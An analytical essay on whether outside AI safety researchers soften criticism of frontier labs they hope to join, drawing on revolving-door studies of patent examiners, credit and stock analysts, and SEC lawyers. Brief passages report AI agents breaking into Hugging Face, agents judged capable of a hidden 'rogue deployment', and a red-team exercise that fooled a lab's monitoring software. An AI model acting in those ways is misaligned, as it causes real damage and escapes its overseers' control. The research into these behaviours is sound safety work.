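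Outside researchers can criticise a lab's models, for example by showing that a model flatters its users or helps with a cyberattack. They can also criticise the lab itself, for example by arguing that it broke a promise, lobbied against a sensible law or shouldn't be building such systems at all.

Labs have good reason to want people who find faults in models, because engineers can fix a fault once they know about it. Anthropic's fellowship includes work on model organisms, and MATS fellows supervised by Google DeepMind staff build tests for scheming. A student who exposes an embarrassing fault in a lab's model in a careful paper may well improve her chances of a job there.

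A researcher who finds faults in a model can still lose access to it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) warns that this risk can have "broad chilling effects", since researchers need the same access for their other work. Many wait to see what happens to the first people who try something before copying them, so a lab that cut off one or two researchers could affect what many others test.

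Criticism of a lab is less useful to it and can damage its recruitment. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies are afraid their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. If so, labs have reason to resent critics whom potential recruits respect, but also to answer them. Wiblin describes an outcry over a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Wiblin thinks the promised changes are too small.

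There appears to be no public record of a frontier lab rejecting an applicant for criticising it. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason. Labs have hired some critics. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of an OpenAI safety team in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Anthropic hired him the same month, but he had criticised its competitor and was among the best-known researchers in the field. When Joe Carlsmith explained his decision to work at Anthropic, he publicly discussed the argument that the company might be doing more harm than good, but he already had the job.

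The best-documented case of possible punishment involves employees. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

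OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation found the three had violated policies on sensitive information. The company denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns. Wiblin thought the reasons OpenAI gave the researchers were probably pretexts, though he also cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the firings began with a leak investigation. OpenAI hasn't explained what the breach was, so outsiders can't tell who is right. An applicant who reads about the case may still conclude it is safer not to be too friendly with the lab's outside investigators.

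### How criticism can disappear

Suppose a fellow suspects that a lab released a model before finishing a safety test it had promised to carry out. She could withhold her criticism in several ways:

| What she does | In this case | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | She tells nobody | Her own later admission |
| Softens her wording | She writes that future releases "would benefit from fuller testing" | An earlier draft |
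| Avoids the topic | She never compares the lab's promises with its releases, so she doesn't find out whether she was right | A record of projects she considered and dropped |
| Complains privately | She emails a friend at the lab | The email |

A private complaint may be the quickest way to get the test done. But the public, regulators and other researchers who may have noticed something similar don't learn about the broken promise. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes such a case inside Anthropic. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and publicly accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat: "It's what we've all been saying." Until then, an outsider who counted public statements would have missed that conversation.

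Surveys and interviews can uncover some of this hidden criticism, but the people with the most to hide are the least likely to take part. *Going public* (2023), an interview study of commercial AI labs, had a small sample, partly because people worried about how candid they could be. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on interviews with people who promote ethics work inside technology companies. Even these participants hesitated to be recorded or quoted. One said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky.

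Opt-in bias of this kind can badly distort the results. In a hypothetical group of 100 outside researchers, 40 have withheld criticism of a lab. If half of those 40 answer a survey, along with nine-tenths of the other 60, 20 of the 74 respondents will have withheld criticism. The survey's estimate will be 27 per cent instead of 40, even if everyone who answers is honest. The survey could also overestimate the rate if people with a grievance are especially keen to respond.

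Anonymity should make it easier to criticize the labs. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends anonymous surveys and private interviews for lab employees who might censor themselves in front of outside reviewers. But few people do safety research outside the labs, and a researcher's topic, city and mentor may be enough to identify them.

Social scientists sometimes use a list experiment to ask about things people are reluctant to admit. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have held back criticism of a lab because I might want to work there." Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, an estimated 30 per cent of people have held back, and nobody has had to admit it. But the method needs a lot of people. With 100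 in each group, and answers that typically differ from the average by about one, the margin of error would be roughly 28 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 770 people in each group, more than all the fellows MATS has ever had.

### Testimony about holding back

The most direct testimony about people outside the labs comes from Brangus's 2026 essay *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*. Brangus reports that many people in AI safety consciously criticise frontier labs less in public to keep good relationships with them, and adds, "Many of them have told me so." Brangus doesn't name these people, say how many there were, or give examples of the criticism they withheld.

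Brangus's explanation of why these relationships matter is more speculative. Labs sometimes give safety organisations early access to models, and a researcher's plans may involve working with a lab later. "Working with" a lab could equally mean a joint project or a job, so the essay is better evidence of general caution than of an audition effect. Brangus, an outsider with friends at Anthropic, also has the impression that its staff frown on colleagues who are openly very critical of the company.

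In November 2025, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI joined an argument on LessWrong about whether Anthropic's leaders could be trusted. The critic who started it relied partly on sources he would not name, to protect them. Readers can't check what these sources told him, but their anonymity suggests that some people with knowledge of the company will complain about it only if nobody can trace the complaint to them. The participants argued mostly about Anthropic's record and how to criticise a company fairly, so the exchange provides little evidence about job-seekers.

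*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity. If the 42 per cent refers only to those who had kept quiet, about a third of all respondents feared blacklisting. Job applicants could have the same fear, since it concerns future employers. But the question covered concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety, so it would count someone who kept quiet about doubts over a sales demonstration. It also asked about speaking up in meetings, which is very different from publishing a criticism.

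Nobody appears to have asked outside researchers whether their job prospects affect what they say about labs. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, but on how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the safety community should do. The interviewer found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. So experts will disagree with their colleagues about strategy when asked, though this is probably less risky than accusing a potential employer of misconduct.

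An applicant might keep quiet even if no lab has ever punished a critic. The fellow in the earlier example had a 31 per cent chance of an offer if she did the standard experiment. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the lab would reject her over a critical post, publishing it lowers her chance of an offer to about 28 per cent. This is a small loss, but a post by an unknown student is also unlikely to change what the lab does, so she could reasonably decide not to risk it. If hundreds of students make the same decision, the public loses a good deal of criticism. But a well-argued post might impress the lab, and a student who expected that would have a career reason to publish.

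### Outsiders who criticise labs anyway

Some outsiders with close ties to the labs criticise their conduct. Alan Chan and Sam Manning are research fellows who have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), they say that labs have often failed to deploy safeguards on the models they use internally. They gave their names, so their co-authors at the labs could easily find out what they said. It is unknown whether either would want a job at a lab.

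Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who has collaborated with Anthropic, is another example. In 2025 Anthropic relaxed its security requirements shortly before releasing a model that would have had to meet them, and Greenblatt said publicly that the change might significantly reduce security.

METR has published unwelcome findings while relying on the labs for access. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software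 with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

These findings are mainly about models and safeguards, which is criticism a lab can use, and the companies had cooperated with the study. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack came closer to criticising a company's conduct, because OpenAI had failed to prevent its agents from doing real damage. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that OpenAI had brought METR in and that METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak credits METR with revealing the scale of the incident. Redwood Research also published a report on the attack.

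Both organisations have shown that outsiders can work closely with a lab and still publish bad news about it. But their reports appear under the organisation's name, and their staff investigate such incidents as part of their job. A fellow who publishes similar criticism alone has less protection and may have no job to go back to.

Researchers may also be more willing to criticise some labs than others. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says AI safety researchers are quick to criticise labs whose safeguards they consider inadequate. Brangus thinks people in AI safety have particularly strong incentives not to criticise Anthropic. Both could be right, because a researcher who hopes to join Anthropic risks little by attacking a company she would never work for. One could check this by comparing how researchers react when two labs do the same thing. However, people tend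 to apply to labs they already think well of, so a researcher lenient towards Anthropic may sincerely trust it more.

### Why employees' protests say little about applicants

Working at a lab doesn't stop everyone from objecting to what the labs do. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on the speed of AI development. After Coxon's resignation in September, employees at several labs met to discuss how to raise awareness of the risks, according to the Irish Times, and some urged top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

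Applicants are in a weaker position than employees. A lab that fires an employee loses someone it has trained and may upset that person's colleagues, but it can reject an applicant without giving a reason and hire the next person on the list. Employees can also sign a letter together, so that no signatory stands out, while applicants compete with one another. But employees have more to lose in some ways, since they may own valuable equity and know confidential information. Applicants could therefore be more or less cautious than employees, and we can't tell which from the number of signatures on a letter, nor how many employees agreed with it but were afraid to sign.

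Calling for slower development also became less risky for applicants during 2026. In September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed. An applicant could now make the same argument without contradicting the people she hoped to work for. A better test of her willingness to speak would be whether she makes an argument that labs still reject, such as that they should shut down.

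### Other reasons for silence

Some people have kept quiet because of a contract. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which prohibited them from criticising the company, and threatened to take away equity they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future.

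Anthropic also asked some departing employees to sign agreements of this kind, which barred them from revealing that the agreements existed. Neel Nanda has confirmed he signed one and says Anthropic has since released him from it. After Oliver Habryka made the practice public in 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was removing these terms and would not enforce them. Such agreements don't bind people who have only applied for a job, but former lab employees work throughout the outside field, and for a time some of them could not criticise their old employer or explain why.

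Friendship may also make people reluctant to criticise the labs. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* imagines a world in which oil companies and environmental activists belong to one community and go to the same parties, and says AI safety works like this. Someone with a friend at Anthropic might soften a criticism of the company to avoid hurting that friend, even if she would never apply for a job there herself.

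Many people who don't criticise a lab approve of it. When a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why Anthropic gets "a pass", a reply in *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety* suggested that people at Anthropic are more optimistic about how hard it is to make AI safe, and think that safety research needs access to frontier models. Anyone who shares those beliefs has less to criticise. In the LessWrong argument, an Anthropic employee claimed that most people he talks to think the situation would be worse without the company, even at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI. Someone from the institute asked him to say "some" of its employees instead.

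Critics also have to satisfy other safety researchers. In the same argument, Richard Ngo said that a good critic should state a standard of behaviour and compare the company with it, instead of just making accusations. He acknowledged that this makes criticism harder, and disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. Higher standards may improve published criticism, but they could also discourage a junior researcher who has noticed something wrong and can't yet prove it.

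Comparing people's anonymous and public statements about a lab could separate approval from caution, because people who sincerely approve should say much the same in both. To find out why the others were cautious, one could follow researchers who wanted lab jobs and then took permanent posts elsewhere. Most would keep their friends and still need access to models, so if they became more critical, the most likely explanation would be that they no longer needed to impress a lab. Nobody seems to have tried this in AI safety, but economists have made similar comparisons among patent examiners and credit analysts, whose leniency towards a possible employer is easier to measure.

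## What happened in other professions where reviewers hoped to join the firms they reviewed?

Patent examiners, credit analysts and stock analysts have all tended to favour firms that later hired them. The effect is modest on average and appears mainly in decisions about likely employers. In the rest of their work, reviewers who leave for industry are often at least as good as their colleagues, and the prospect of a bank job seems to have made some credit analysts more accurate. Economists use the term "revolving door" for the movement of staff between reviewers and the firms they review. They can study it much more closely than the job hopes of AI safety researchers, because examiners and analysts make many comparable decisions, each with a date and a name.

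### Patent examiners

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied the US Patent and Trademark Office. The office sends each new application to a group of examiners who specialise in that technology and assigns it to one of them more or less at random. That examiner decides whether to grant the patent and how much it should cover. A supervisor has to approve the decision, but supervisors are busy and their approval is mostly a formality.

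Most inventors pay a law firm to write their patent application and deal with the patent office, so the examiner sees the firm's name on every exchange. Many examiners later join these firms. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while a patent attorney can start at as much as $160,000.

Tabakovic and Wollmann linked 1,023,669 patent decisions made between 2001 and 2016 to the examiners responsible and to lists of where former examiners worked. Examiners who later joined law firms had handled about 7 per cent of the applications. They granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. This range is the same in the July 2024 revision and in Tabakovic and Wollmann's 2018 summary for the Cato Institute.

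The lowest estimate adjusts for how generous each examiner generally is and how often each firm succeeds with other examiners. Even with a million decisions, its margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The revised version is still a working paper and has not been formally peer reviewed.

### Did examiners want a job, or just like the firm?

An examiner may favour a future employer for reasons other than wanting a job there. She may have always liked the firm, and granted its patents and applied to work there for that reason. The firm may have sent her unusually good patent applications, which gave her a high opinion of it. Or the firm may have looked for examiners who had happened to treat it generously, which would be a selection effect. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested these explanations in several ways.

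Patent examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them but didn't. Examiners can't know which firms will have vacancies, but they may well know where they want to live, which could give them a reason to favour several firms there. Their grant rate was 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city. Liking the future employer would not explain this generosity to its neighbours. Nor would firms choosing to hire examiners who had been generous to them, since these firms never hired the examiner.

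A patent examiner who favors firms in a particular city might simply be fond of the city. To check this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at where examiners had studied, since people often take jobs near their old universities. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, but examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. If local loyalty were the reason, both groups should have shown it, unless the people who left were more attached to those places.

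The favouritism also varied with the job market. In years when private employment grew strongly, examiners' grant rates were about 16 percentage points higher for their future employers, compared with 7.4 points in weak years. Better job prospects might explain this difference more easily than affection for the firm, which has no obvious reason to double during a boom.

The patents that examiners granted to their future employers were also worse, judging by citations from later patents, a common if rough measure of quality. They received 21 to 27 per cent fewer. If examiners had approved these applications because they were strong, the patents should have been cited at least as often as others, so the gap is evidence against that explanation. But examiners may have approved weaker applications because they liked the firms, not because they hoped to work there. The results for neighbouring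 firms and for boom years are better evidence that the hope of a job was responsible.

Examiners also granted broader patents to firms that later hired them. They usually make applicants add limiting language, which lengthens the shortest independent claim by about 65 words on average. For future employers, the increase was 11.5 to 13.9 words smaller. The data on claims contain errors that Tabakovic and Wollmann could not fix, so this result is less reliable than the one on grants.

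Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that an examiner may just avoid annoying someone she will soon want an important favour from, which requires no secret deal. She can still show the firm that she is clever. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they compare her to an academic reviewer who discusses a paper's weaknesses in a sophisticated way and then dismisses them.

### Credit analysts

Credit analysts judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies to work at firms they had rated. It compared the analysts' ratings with those of benchmark agencies to account for real changes in a firm's finances.

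Suppose an analyst and a benchmark agency give a company the same rating. A year later, the agency has raised its rating by one step, while the analyst, who is about to join the company, has raised theirs by two. The company's finances probably improved, which would explain one step, but the analyst's extra step looks like a favour. The real analysis covered many ratings and was much more complex than this hypothetical example.

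Cornaggia and her colleagues found that departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no evidence that they did so for the other firms they rated. If the analysts had simply become careless or cheerful before leaving, they would probably have inflated every firm's ratings. Judged against market measures of the employers' credit quality, the inflated ratings had also become less informative. The effect was fairly small. Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings typically spread around their average.

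In *The job rating game*, Kempf (2020) found that the prospect of a new job could also improve ratings. She studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings of securitised products, which are investments backed by pools of loans such as mortgages. The investment banks that put these products together often recruited the analysts. By December 2015, 67 of the analysts had left for one of 20 major investment banks, 94 had gone elsewhere and 84 were still at Moody's, according to ProMarket, an economics publication.

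Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected each rating. A separate team made these corrections, so analysts couldn't hide their own mistakes. She compared analysts who rated the same type of product at the same time. According to her summary of the article, banks were 78 per cent more likely to hire an analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation better than average. That is an increase of 5.5 percentage points.

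Banks could have produced this result by picking the best analysts. To find out whether analysts also tried harder, Kempf compared the same people when their chances of a bank job were better and worse. She used sudden changes in the number of banking positions and, separately, the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other products. A former colleague at a bank can help an analyst get in, but his departure shouldn't make her own products easier to rate. By both methods, a one-standard-deviation increase in an analyst's chance of a bank job improved her accuracy by 38 to 44 per cent, which resembles a beneficial audition effect.

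Kempf also found favouritism. Optimism about a particular bank's products made that bank more likely to hire an analyst, but optimistic ratings did not improve her chances with banks in general. ProMarket reports that in the 2017 version of the research, analysts who moved to banks rated their future employers' products no differently on average from other products, but their performance on those products got worse just before they left.

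Kempf argues that the hope of a bank job can do more good than harm to analysts' ratings, because almost every rating helps an analyst show her skill, while only a few involve the bank she will join. In the 2017 version of the paper, analysts were almost four times more likely to be hired soon by a bank whose products they were not rating than by one whose products they were rating.

These results compare Moody's analysts only with one another, so an analyst who was more accurate than her colleagues could still have been badly wrong. During the decade the results cover, inflated ratings of securitised products helped cause a financial crisis.

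### Stock analysts

Stock analysts forecast companies' profits and advise investors on whether to buy their shares. In *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, Lourie (2019) examined analysts in the year before they joined a company they covered. They were more optimistic about that company than other analysts were in their profit forecasts, target prices and recommendations. They were also more pessimistic about companies that did not hire them. Lourie thinks this suggests deliberate bias, but he can't completely rule out more innocent explanations.

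One of his tests makes merely liking the company a less plausible explanation. Some analysts spent at least a year in another job before joining a company they had once covered. According to Business Insider, these analysts showed no change in their final year of forecasting. They presumably liked the company too, but they had no immediate prospect of a job there. The analysts whom companies hired were also less accurate on average than their peers, so companies don't seem to have hired them for their forecasting skill.

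Biwen Zhang of the University of California, Berkeley, also found that analysts who moved to investment firms wrote more favourably, in the year before the move, about shares in which their future employer had large holdings (IR Impact, *Sell-side analysts positive on buy-side holdings in year before career transition*, 2021). They did this most for small companies and those that few other analysts covered, where one analyst's opinion can have more influence.

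### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sues companies that mislead investors. Many of its lawyers later join private law firms, some of which defend companies against the SEC. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) covers 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58 per cent of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 31 per cent had joined private law firms and 11 per cent had gone elsewhere.

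deHaan and colleagues treated a lawyer as tough if a case brought in more money, led to criminal proceedings or included charges against the company's chief executive. In cases that involved payments, lawyers who later joined law firms won larger sums. The other two outcomes did not differ between them and the rest.

The clearest result concerned SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defended clients against the agency. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than a typical one, was associated with 28 per cent higher payments in the lawyer's SEC cases, a 6.8 per cent greater likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent greater likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Ability might explain some of this, since good lawyers win more and get better offers. But lawyers who left for other firms were not generally tougher, and the results held after deHaan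 and colleagues controlled for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving.

Some lawyers who joined specialist firms showed signs of leniency. Their enforcement was weaker on some measures if they were based in Washington, where they had better access to senior officials, or if their new firms already employed many former SEC staff. These firms may have wanted people with connections as well as expertise.

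A larger weakness is that the study starts only after the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have let a case drop earlier, and the SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated but never charged. Michael Smallberg, who investigated the revolving door for the Project On Government Oversight, made a similar point to The New York Times. His organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the research on whether the revolving door weakens SEC enforcement as inconclusive.

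### Why did some studies find favouritism and others better work?

Kempf noticed that researchers tend to find favouritism when they look at reviewers' decisions about their own future employers, but when they look at all of a reviewer's work, they tend to find that reviewers who leave for industry are tougher or more accurate.

| Study | Decisions about the future employer | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|
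| Tabakovic and Wollmann | More patents granted, with fewer citations | Patents with 6 to 9 per cent more citations than colleagues' patents |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Inflated ratings | No sign of inflation |
| Kempf | Worse ratings just before leaving | More accurate than colleagues |
| Lourie | More optimistic | More pessimistic |
| deHaan and colleagues | Not measured | Tougher, for lawyers who joined specialist firms |

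The SEC lawyers fit this explanation well. They sued companies but later joined law firms, so they could be tough without harming a future employer. A firm that defends companies against the SEC might even prefer to hire a lawyer who had been hard to beat.

The stock analysts fit less well, because they were less accurate than their peers. Perhaps companies hired them for their contacts or ability to talk to investors. The prospect of a job improves someone's work only if the employer wants people who do that work well and can identify them.

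All five studies classify reviewers by the jobs they eventually got, so they count people who tried to please a firm and were turned down among those who stayed or went elsewhere. If many of these people were lenient too, the true effect of wanting a job is larger than the published estimates. Tabakovic and Wollmann's results for nearby firms reduce this problem but don't remove it, because those examiners had all moved to some law firm.

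### Disclosure and look-back rules

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US credit rating agencies to disclose when an analyst moves to an organisation she helped to rate. They must also carry out a look-back review, re-examining ratings she worked on to check whether a conflict of interest influenced them.

Both rules take effect after the analyst has left, so an investor who relies on an inflated rating may not learn about the conflict until later. But an analyst who expects a review has a reason to be careful, especially in her final year.

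Kempf reports that Cornaggia and colleagues used the disclosures to show that departing analysts inflated ratings. But there doesn't appear to be good published evidence on whether the rules have reduced ratings inflation. Kempf's study can't answer this because she deliberately ended it in 2009, before the rules existed. A before-and-after comparison would have to separate the effect of the rules from other changes in credit markets after the crisis.

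Industry rules required stock analysts to report any "actual, material conflict of interests", which would include applying for a job at a company they were writing about. In the 2014 version of his study, Lourie read hundreds of reports by analysts who later joined companies they covered and found no such disclosure. He knew of only one case of an analyst facing enforcement action for this. The Dodd-Frank rules put the duty to report on the rating agency instead, and a change of employer is easier to verify than a private job application.

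Auditors face a stricter rule under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A listed company must wait at least a year before hiring its auditor's former employees for key positions. Kempf warns, as do Tabakovic and Wollmann, that restrictions on moving to better-paid work may deter good people from becoming examiners or analysts, and may leave those who take the jobs with less reason to excel.

### How well does the comparison fit AI safety?

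Unlike examiners and analysts, most AI safety researchers don't judge specific firms. A student who studies how language models store facts, for example, makes no decision about a lab that could be measured for leniency. The closest counterparts are evaluators, such as METR's staff, who test a lab's models and publish conclusions that could affect the company. Some of them may later want to work for that lab.

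The evidence from patents and ratings is a good reason to expect some leniency from evaluators who hope to work at the labs they evaluate. They might accept a lab's explanation for a strange result, end a test early or describe a borderline finding as reassuring. They could do any of these without a job offer, or even a clear intention to please anyone.

Close contact could also make a reviewer more sympathetic to a firm, even if she isn't hoping for a job there. An article in ProMarket suggests that SEC lawyers may absorb defence lawyers' hostility to shareholder lawsuits because they work with defence lawyers constantly and rarely meet plaintiffs' lawyers. Evaluators who spend months with a lab's staff might similarly come to share their outlook.

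The effect could be larger in AI safety than in these professions for two reasons. First, there are few employers. A Moody's analyst could usually impress a bank with honest ratings of other banks' products. If an evaluator tests models from every frontier lab, nearly all of her work concerns a possible employer, though she might impress one lab by being tough on another. Second, the pay gap may be wider. In their summary for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann say the gap between examiners' and practitioners' pay is fairly narrow, so the problem may be worse among other regulators. If labs offer evaluators a bigger rise than law firms offer examiners, the temptation should be greater.

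Working in a team should make evaluators less lenient toward labs they hope to join. A patent examiner decides largely alone, but several people usually write an AI safety evaluation, and a colleague who doesn't want to join the lab can object to a generous conclusion.

A patent law firm gains nothing from a rejected application, but labs have a use for people who find faults in their models. An evaluator could therefore impress a lab by being tough, much as SEC lawyers seem to have benefited from winning cases. The lab may still resent a public conclusion that it should not release its model. If so, the hope of a job would affect what an evaluator concludes more than how she tests the model.

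It is less clear whether the hope of being hired would also make safety evaluators more accurate, as it did at Moody's. Kempf told ProMarket that the benefits in other professions depend on how visible individual performance is, how much personal reputation matters and how much skill the hiring industry needs. Frontier labs need highly skilled people, and reputations matter in a small field. But Moody's had a separate team that corrected bad ratings, whereas a mistaken, reassuring safety evaluation may go unnoticed until the model causes harm, so a lab would find it hard to tell careful evaluators from lucky ones.

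Researchers could adapt Cornaggia and colleagues' method to evaluators. When two organisations test the same model, researchers could check whether evaluators who later joined the lab had been more reassuring than the other organisation. They would also need to check whether the gap opened shortly before the move, and whether the same people were equally reassuring about other labs. With so few evaluations and job changes, collecting enough cases could take many years.

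The comparison is much weaker for how researchers choose topics. The patent office assigns applications, so an examiner can be generous to a firm but can't choose to review a different one. The nearest equivalent in these studies is an SEC lawyer's decision not to pursue a case, which deHaan and colleagues could not observe. The GitHub developers who moved to more visible projects while looking for jobs are better evidence about topic choice, even though they weren't reviewing anyone.

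## Can the outside field supply the labs and stay independent?

An outside field is independent of the labs if it can set its own agenda, keep experienced people, and publish conclusions that labs don't want to hear. It could do all three and still send people to the labs every year. The pipeline of fellowships and job offers mainly affects the first two, and it does the most harm when the field trains newcomers without creating jobs worth staying in.

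The outside field sets its own agenda if researchers can find money and a mentor for questions that no lab has asked. It keeps experienced people if they still have good reason to stay after five years, when they can lead projects. Researchers can publish unwelcome conclusions if doing so doesn't lose them their next grant, access to the next model to test, or their next job. METR's reports show that some outsiders can already publish such conclusions, at least with an organisation behind them.

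### The case for supplying the labs

Labs seem to have few safety researchers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. This is a columnist's rough estimate, but if it means about 300 people, 30 good recruits would make the group a tenth larger. Fellowships can train such people quickly. The autumn 2026 fellowship at MATS lasts ten weeks, and MATS says the researchers it has trained have co-authored more than 215 papers.

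People who move to a lab may also get outside ideas used. A researcher who had just accepted a job on a frontier lab's safety team made this argument when weighing up the move. An outsider has to hope that the people who build AI systems will read her paper, believe it and change what they do, whereas if she worked at a lab, persuading them would be part of her manager's job. This matters more if very powerful AI is only a few years away, because outside work would have little time to reach the labs.

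The same researcher also gave reasons not to join. One is that far more people want to work on lab safety teams than the labs can hire, so the runner-up for a job may be nearly as good as the person who gets it. If so, a lab that recruits a senior evaluator from METR gains only the difference between her and the runner-up, while METR may lose someone it can't replace.

80,000 Hours' careers guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated August 2024) gives reasons to think candidates are less interchangeable. It argues that a job offer suggests the recipient would do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest labs are short of talent. If so, recruits help the labs more, but they are also the people whose loss hurts the outside field most.

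The guide's overall advice is "it's complicated". It describes some safety jobs at labs as among the most useful anywhere, but advises against most other jobs there unless the applicant has great trust in the company. It also says government institutes, non-profits and universities offer many more good alternatives than they used to. A footnote discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. A newcomer may struggle to find careers advice from anyone with no ties to a lab, though this connection doesn't make the guide's advice wrong.

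### The case for refusing

Another writer always answers "No" when promising software engineers ask whether to work at a frontier lab. The writer believes that the labs mainly produce research that brings dangerous AI closer, and that most of their safety work either helps them build stronger models or gives them an excuse to do so. The writer also thinks anyone a lab would hire for machine-learning research is probably good enough to do excellent research elsewhere.

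If every outside researcher took this advice, the audition effect would disappear, because nobody would be hoping for a lab job. The field would also stop losing experienced people to the labs. But someone would have to pay the researchers who stayed outside, and the writer doesn't say who. One defence of taking lab jobs is that when a committed researcher turns down an offer, the job goes to a runner-up who may care less about safety. The committed researcher then competes for scarce grants, so either she or someone like her goes unfunded. This defence works only while a shortage of money limits the number of outside posts.

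If every outside researcher refused to work at the labs, the labs would also have fewer staff who welcome outside scrutiny. Without people like Tomek Korbak, METR's former contact at OpenAI, outsiders might find it harder to learn what happened in an incident such as the Hugging Face attack.

Refusing jobs also would not stop labs from using safety research to build stronger models, since they can read whatever outsiders publish. The writer's objection therefore applies to some research topics as well as to employers. This may be partly why the writer recommends policy and technical governance as the most urgent and neglected areas, though the list of alternatives also includes several technical non-profits.

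### Who sets the agenda?

Ideas have travelled from the outside field to the labs as well as the other way. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which labs later took up. MATS claims in *One program, three ways to contribute* to have incubated research on sparse autoencoders for interpretability. If so, some of the outsiders who seemed to be following Anthropic into the topic were working on an idea that came partly from outside the labs.

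In both cases, though, labs could use the idea once someone had shown it was promising. Questions whose answers no lab expects to use are a harder test. In the discussion of the new lab employee's arguments, one commenter wondered why so many people outside the labs do and fund the same kinds of safety work as the labs. Another replied that outsiders can get labs to take up work they might otherwise neglect.

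The AI Risk Mitigation Fund supports researchers at non-profits and universities. In *The case for independent AI safety funding*, it argues more broadly that labs have a financial incentive to prefer safety measures that help their business and to play down serious risks. It says labs also favour research that suits their strengths, such as overseeing large models and testing them for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders, it argues, may be more comfortable disagreeing with the labs, and can try methods that labs may adopt later.

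The fund says labs largely neglect mechanistic interpretability on small models, adversarial robustness (making models reliable when someone tries to trick them) and alignment theory. The page is undated and calls the $10 million AI Safety Fund recent, so the list may be old. Silva's count of conference papers suggests that theory is still neglected but interpretability as a whole is not. The fund also says that labs don't focus on training newcomers, which is less true now that Anthropic and OpenAI run fellowships.

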